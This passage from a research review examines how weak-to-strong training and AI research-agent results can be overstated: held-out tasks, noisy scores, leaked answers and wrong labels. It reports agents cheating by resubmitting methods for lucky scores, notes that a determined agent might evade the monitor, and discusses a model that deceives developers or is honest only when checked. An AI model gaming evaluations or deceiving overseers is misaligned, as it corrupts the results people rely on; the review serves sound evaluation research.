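The researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scores. Chen and colleagues note both facts, call the agents' figure biased upwards, and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. For a fairer comparison, they ran 30 further runs in which agents started from the human proposals and improved them with the usual number of scores. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

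Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that agents may not need human guidance. The result also suggests that much of the human proposals' disadvantage came from having only one try. The evidence is imperfect because the agents could abandon a human idea after giving it a fair chance.

### Cheating, and limits that a lucky method can pass

The August study gave agents fewer ways to cheat. They submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. A language model checked the code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data. Each agent also had to describe its method in writing before it saw a score, so it could not invent the reasoning afterwards.

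After the runs, a second monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods and flagged 39 (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. One of these re-runs reached the top three of its ranking, but none of the flagged methods became a reported result. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might avoid it.

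Luck can also affect whether a method meets its constraints. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but with 200 to 300 questions per ability, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count as clear. The ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every method passed.

In a longer run on a larger model, GLM-4-32B, agents made 341 submissions under a limit on how often the model could refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues write that the best accepted method passed that limit by "nothing at all". A rejected method scored more than twice as high, mainly because it refused more. When agents try hundreds of methods and the refusal rate is measured with noise, the winner will often be a method that only just passed, and some of these winners will have passed by luck. The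 winner's refusal rate therefore needs a fresh measurement at the end as much as its score does.

One of the study's experiments did not use the separate test. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the distance to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the agent optimized its solutions against Petri audits, so the 65% is a development score.

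### Validation and test scores in other research agents

Other groups have measured how far agents' validation scores drift from their test scores. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied agents on MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions in which an agent can win simulated medals. An agent writes many candidate programs and enters the one with the best validation score. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) report that choosing by test score instead raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gain is at least as large as the one from the best combination of search strategy and program-revision operations that Toledo and colleagues found, which raised the medal rate on an easier version of the benchmark from 39.6% to 47.7%.

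Part of the gain is illusory, because the program with the highest test score has usually had some luck on the test. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the rest to several causes. Agents reported their own validation scores and could inflate them. A bug could produce a score that was too good. When agents split the data differently each time, a poor program could win because it got an easy split.

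Their own system, AIRA2, removes these causes one by one. It splits the labelled data once, giving the agents 80% for training. A separate program scores each candidate on another 10%, and the agents see only the score. AIRA2 uses the last 10% only to choose the final entry. With this arrangement, the average entry ranked above 81.5% of human competitors after 24 hours and above 83.1% after 72, whereas earlier agents got worse in long searches.

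Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier work came from noisy evaluation and not from memorized data. The distinction helps anyone repairing such a system, because it is easier to keep splits consistent than to build agents that never memorize. But the two faults are much alike for someone reading a score, because a team that picks a program whose split was easy has still overfitted to the evaluation.

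Bertran and colleagues found that agents can work well with far less feedback. In one condition, they told the agents only whether each new model was the best so far, with a limit of 50 submissions and seven improvements. On all eight datasets, the resulting models were at least as good as those built by agents that saw full scores. On the five classification datasets, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points.

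It is not clear why these agents behaved so much better than those in the April study. They had validation sets of 5,000 examples or more and a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches. Like the agents in Anthropic's August study, they also submitted trained models and never saw the questions used for scoring, whereas the April agents could see the test questions and submitted predictions. The studies differ in too many respects to attribute the better behaviour to any one of these factors. Still, asking for a trained model instead of a list of predictions is an easy precaution, and it rules out any method that works by analysing the test questions.

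Bertran and colleagues also used their short descriptions of methods to detect overfitting. Fresh agents that rebuilt the methods from descriptions of at most 128 tokens fell short at all 38 checkpoints where the original agents had overfitted. They also fell short at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, and these 6 were false alarms.

A weak-to-strong team could do the same by giving a fresh agent a short description of the winning method, the weak labels and no scoring service. If the original PGR came from selecting seeds, the fresh agent's PGR should be lower. But "choose the most frequent answer" fits in a short description, so a fresh agent would easily reproduce its high score.

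## What success on held-out tasks and models does not show

Suppose a team has followed all of this advice. It fixed its method before anyone opened the held-out tasks, and the method recovered 80% of the gap on them, even with a student model from a new family. The team now uses the method to train a model that judges programs too complicated for any person to check. It expects the model to judge them well, which depends on four assumptions that holding tasks out does not test:

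1. The programs resemble the held-out tasks in whatever made the method work there.
2. Human reviewers' mistakes are about as hard for the new model to copy as a small model's mistakes were for the students in the test.
3. The new model can tell which programs are safe, and weak labels can bring this out, even though it never read the answers in pretraining.
4. The ground-truth labels behind the 80% were right.

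### What the held-out tasks represent

A team that holds out 14 of its 22 tasks at random can use them to estimate how well the method would do on other tasks of the same kind. The estimate doesn't extend to tasks without ground-truth labels, because those had no chance of being picked. Holding out 1,400 tasks instead of 14 would cut the standard error of the average PGR to a tenth, but the average would still describe only tasks with ground-truth labels.

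Ground-truth labels usually exist because people can judge the task, but there are exceptions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a model pairs of blog posts and asked which one a man had written. Five human annotators got only 60% right on 100 test pairs, with a standard error of about 5 points, but the correct answers were on record because the bloggers had reported their own gender. The researchers' algorithm uses no human labels. It searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the pretrained model can predict from one another, then uses them to steer the model. The steered model got about 80% right, roughly the same as when it was steered with the correct labels.

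Predicting a blog author's gender is closer to the real problem than a test on questions people can answer. But somebody still knew the answers, and the model had probably read many blogs whose authors mention their gender.

The same researchers built a task that the algorithm was bound to fail. In each pair of poems, only one mentioned the sun, and that one counted as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better. The algorithm did no better than guessing, because it can find only a concept that the model already connects with the question. Without the answer key, a team would have had a set of consistent labels and no sign that they were based on the wrong concept.

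Uncheckable tasks will probably also be harder than the held-out ones. Burns and colleagues tested how far success on easy chess puzzles carries over to hard ones, using difficulty ratings based on how people fare against each puzzle. They trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles only, with rating cutoffs between 800 and 1,300, and tested them on puzzles of all ratings. On average, the models did well and beat the same models without this training. The benefit often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or higher, but on those rated 2,000 or more, the trained models did about as well as the ones without this training or slightly worse. A team whose held-out puzzles stopped at 1,500 would not have found this failure.

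This experiment used correct labels on easy examples instead of weak labels on all examples. On language tasks, large models trained on the easy examples often did well. Labeling only easy examples may be the more realistic design, because reviewers who know they can't judge some programs might label only the ones they understand. Burns and colleagues write that it is unclear which design is more relevant.

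### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues say their experiment differs from the supervision of superhuman models in two main ways. One is that future models may copy their supervisors more easily. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so a very capable one should be good at predicting what a human reviewer would say. If people train it on their own judgements, it might learn to output those predictions, mistakes included, instead of the best answers it could give. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the answers of the small model that supervised it in the experiment.

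When small models supervised larger ones, larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This trend is not clearly good news for much larger models, because it may only mean that large pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of small ones. A larger model probably predicts people better, so the trend could reverse with human supervisors.

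One experiment tested how much the ease of copying matters by making the supervisor easier to copy. The supervisor was a linear probe that used some of a model's internal features, and the student was a probe that used all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the supervisor's mistakes were replaced with random ones at the same rate, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

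A second experiment made copying trivial for whole language models. The researchers added a sentence to every prompt saying that the answer was "correct" or "incorrect", according to the weak label, and asking the student what it thought. The average PGR across tasks almost disappeared:

| Training method | Original prompts | Weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
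| Confidence objective | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

If a student copied its supervisor on a random share of the questions and did as well as the ceiling on the rest, its PGR would be one minus that share. A PGR of 0.8 would then correspond to copying on 20% of the questions, and a PGR of 0.046 to copying on about 95%.

The confidence objective still helped on several tasks, but its average effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The objective probably failed because it gives little weight to the student's own answer at first. By the time that weight has grown, a student that can read the weak label has probably learned to repeat it, so the objective reinforces the copying.

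This method had raised the median PGR to nearly 80% with GPT-4, a held-out model. The added sentence changed neither the questions nor their correct answers. The team could not have foreseen this problem from the original held-out results, because copying was fairly hard in all of those tasks too.

The experiment is deliberately extreme because it prints the reviewer's verdict next to each program. A future model will have to predict that verdict and will sometimes be wrong, so its PGR could fall anywhere between the two columns of the table.

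Later studies have the same limitation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) acknowledges that its strong model could learn easily imitated errors, and that an explicitly misaligned supervisor could pass on its misalignment. The researchers had no suitable dataset of malicious human labels to test this. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the strong and weak models differ only in size, but future models may also differ from their supervisors in how they reason and plan. Testing on another model of the same type would not show the effects of those differences.

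### Answers the model may have met in pretraining

The other difference is what Burns and colleagues call *pretraining leakage*. A team can hide the ground-truth labels from its method even though the strong model has already been trained on human answers to similar questions. SciQ, one of the 22 language datasets, consists of simple science questions, and Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models saw similar ones in pretraining. If so, the weak labels only have to draw out human answers the strong model has already learned from. A superhuman model may have learned to recognise unsafe code in another way, such as reinforcement learning, without training on any human explanation of why a particular program is unsafe. That knowledge might be harder to draw out.

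The models had also seen chess in pretraining, including many games between players rated 1,800 or higher. Some large students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same pretrained model with no further training. PGR alone can't show this, because it leaves out the pretrained model's score. Suppose the pretrained model solves 45% of the puzzles, the supervisor 30%, the student 40% after training on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling 60%. The PGR is 0.33, even though training lowered the student's score by 5 percentage points. A paper should therefore report the pretrained model's score beside the other three.

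To test weak-to-strong training without leaked answers, Burns and colleagues turned to images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were based on two DINO models, which learn to represent images without any labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, and the researchers trained a linear probe on each DINO model's features to predict those labels. They tested the probes on another 10,000 photographs. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

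| | DINO ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (weak supervisor) | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Student | 60.7 | 64.2 |
| Strong ceiling | 63.7 | 74.9 |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

Both DINO students clearly beat their supervisor, although neither was pretrained on category labels. Weak-to-strong generalization can therefore occur even when the strong model's pretraining data doesn't include the answers.

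The exact PGRs are less certain. The ceiling probes were trained on only about 40 photographs per category, and a larger labelled set would probably have raised the ceilings and lowered both PGRs. The researchers trained the ResNet-50 probe for 20 passes through the data and the other probe for five, without explaining why. If they chose these numbers by comparing test scores, the PGRs include some of the benefit of ground-truth early stopping.

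Human choices can also influence a model without labels. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that unlabelled images still carry human supervision, because a photographer put an object in the middle of the picture and the people building the dataset decided to include it. DINO-style training uses this by teaching a model to treat altered versions of one picture as the same thing, which makes sense if each picture shows one main object. Lao shows that DINO models improve with more pictures of this kind, but get worse when the training data include more generic scenes. The vision experiment removed the labels from pretraining, but not the human decisions about what counts as an object. People will not have arranged a superhuman model's knowledge in this way for a task they don't understand.

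### Three conditions that ordinary test sets lack

Beyond the two differences that the OpenAI team named, the datasets themselves may make a method look too reliable. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues identified three conditions that real uncheckable tasks may have and ordinary test sets often don't:

- Some other feature of the examples stands out to the model more than their truth.
- Nearly all the training examples have the same correct answer.
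- Some questions have no answer that the model could know.

The researchers built datasets with each condition and tested the two kinds of method described earlier. One kind learns from unlabelled examples, and the other learns from an easier labelled task, in this case judging which of two numbers is larger. The researchers withheld three facts during training: the proportion of true examples, which distracting features the data contained, and which examples had an objective answer.

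The unbalanced datasets, described earlier, hurt most methods at detecting malicious commands. The other two conditions gave these results:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The prompt says that a professor agrees with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| One of the two solutions has extra punctuation | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
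| One of the two solutions is in a different tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |
| The model has to say whether a political statement is accurate | Nearly all methods tracked whether it was left-wing more closely than whether it was accurate |
| The model has to say whether a comment is sexually explicit | Nearly all methods tracked whether it was toxic at least as closely |
| Maths solutions are mixed with political opinions that are neither true nor false | All methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths |

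The professor's opinion resembles the weak label that the OpenAI team wrote into its prompts, since both show the model what someone believes. The professor's opinion gave no information about the truth, and no weak labels rewarded the model for following it, but it still led most methods away from the correct solution.

For the mixed questions, the researchers measured what share of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths. Scores far from the middle indicate confidence, so a good method should spread the scores for maths solutions widely and keep those for opinions close to the middle. The share is 50% if the two groups of scores can't be told apart, and 80% if they have the same average but the maths scores are spread twice as widely. No method reached 60%, although some were good at separating correct from incorrect maths. A team using one of these methods on questions nobody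 can check could not use the method's confidence to tell answers from guesses.

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One trains a single probe on both kinds of data, so that its answers are consistent on the hard task and correct on the easy one. The other combines 128 or 256 unsupervised probes, in the hope that some of them track the truth. One way of combining them reverses the answers of any probe that disagrees with the rest on most examples, and another gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy task. These remedies helped with some of the distracting features. On the political statements, only certain combinations of probes followed accuracy more closely than political leaning. But no method, old or new, reliably did well on any of the three conditions.

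The only fine-tuning the study covered was weak-to-strong training, and some of its datasets are artificial. Its mixture of maths and politics, for example, let some methods sort examples by source. Still, the results show why drawing held-out tasks at random from ordinary benchmarks is not enough, as these benchmarks often lack all three conditions. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method tested this way could fail silently in practice, for example when used to look for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice.

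### Errors in the ground-truth labels

Answer keys can be wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. It is maintained by Epoch AI, a research institute, whose *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%, and 338 problems remain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the new version shows a significant increase in AI mathematical ability, so the errors had probably made the models look less capable than they were.

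Errors of this kind complicate the choice of held-out tasks, because harder tasks are more like the ones humans cannot judge, but fewer people can check their labels.

Whether wrong labels follow a pattern affects how much they distort PGR. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling have true accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on yes-no questions, and 10% of the test labels are wrong at random. The measured accuracies are then 58%, 66% and 74% on average. The gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 20 points to 16, which makes PGR noisier, but these averages still give a PGR of 0.5.

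Errors that the labels share with the supervisor are worse. Suppose that 50 labels in a 1,000-question test are wrong, and the supervisor gives the same wrong answers to those 50 questions. The supervisor's measured score rises from 600 to 650. The student truly answers 700 questions correctly, including 30 of the 50, and matches the wrong labels on the other 20, so its measured score is 690. If the ceiling answers half of the 50 correctly and matches the wrong labels on the rest, its score stays at 800. The measured PGR is 0.27 instead of 0.5, because the student's answers are marked wrong where it corrects the supervisor's mistakes.

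A team that chooses its method by scores on held-out labels will prefer methods that repeat the errors in those labels. When people wrote the labels, the team will favour a student model that predicts what people would say, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues fear this fault in future models, and choosing methods by these labels would make it more likely.

Other tasks besides the rater-preference task also have labels that depend on fallible judgements. For another set of preferences, Wen, Ankner and colleagues used a majority vote of four people as the correct test labels. To label some of their maths solutions, they had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check the intermediate steps. A team could estimate how many of its labels are wrong by having experts re-label a random sample of questions. The questions on which student and supervisor disagree deserve extra checks,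 because the student's measured gain depends on them.

### How researchers can narrow the gap

Burns and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They recommend deliberately varying the experiment, listing its assumptions, and checking whether its methods are useful today.

If a method keeps its PGR when researchers change one feature of the experiment, the result doesn't depend on that feature, at least over the range they tried. If PGR falls, they learn where the method stops working. In the test that puts the weak label in the prompt, researchers could make the added sentence match that label 60%, 75% or 90% of the time instead of always. A team could also measure how well its strong model predicts human reviewers' answers, which requires those answers but no ground truth. Together, the two measurements would give only a rough idea of how much PGR to expect with human supervisors,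 because predicting a person's answer is different from reading it in a prompt.

Burns and colleagues also suggest having people with the knowledge of third-graders supervise today's strongest models. That would show whether human mistakes affect a student the same way a small model's mistakes do. They propose reducing leakage in the rater-preference task by collecting the chatbot answers only from weaker models. In their experiments, some answers came from people or stronger models, so the extra training on the conversation text could have taught the student something its supervisor didn't know.

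A method that passes such tests one at a time could still fail when the conditions they test occur together. For example, the vision experiment avoided leaked labels, but the DINO models had no practice at predicting AlexNet's mistakes. Researchers can vary only the features they think of. In the April 2026 study of AI agents, none of the researchers had predicted the shortcuts the agents found.

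Listing assumptions doesn't show that they are true, but it tells readers when to stop trusting a result. Among those that Burns and colleagues list for an alignment plan based on weak-to-strong training are these:

- The pretrained model is not already deceiving its developers.
- The concept people care about, such as honesty, is natural to the model.
- The elicited concept stays reliable when people train another model against it, or it doesn't need to.
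- The first models that can automate alignment research are only moderately superhuman, with perhaps 10,000 times the effective computing power of their supervisors.

They don't consider these assumptions valid by default. The assumption about computing power is the easiest to examine, because their own models spanned a factor of about ten million in computing power. Held-out tasks provide almost no evidence about the assumption on deception. People can check the answers to all of these tasks, so a model that answers honestly only when people can check would pass every held-out test.

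Practical use shows whether a method works with realistic data and full-scale training. Burns and colleagues propose aligning GPT-4 to follow instructions with supervision no better than GPT-3's, and say that a failure of such methods ever to be useful would suggest the research was on the wrong track. The evidence so far is mixed. The method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 in the April 2026 study gave no clear improvement. In the earlier study by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, however, the researchers trained two assistants from Claude Sonnet 4, one using a reward model trained without human labels and the other using a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants had similar average scores, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

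That result also makes it less likely that the exact labels leaked, since the researchers say this production data was certainly not in the model's pretraining corpus. They could not rule out contamination for their public benchmarks. But the comparison used requests for which Anthropic could also collect good human labels, and another reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, scored the answers. The researchers write that people would still have to check whether a model trained this way interprets its instructions as intended.
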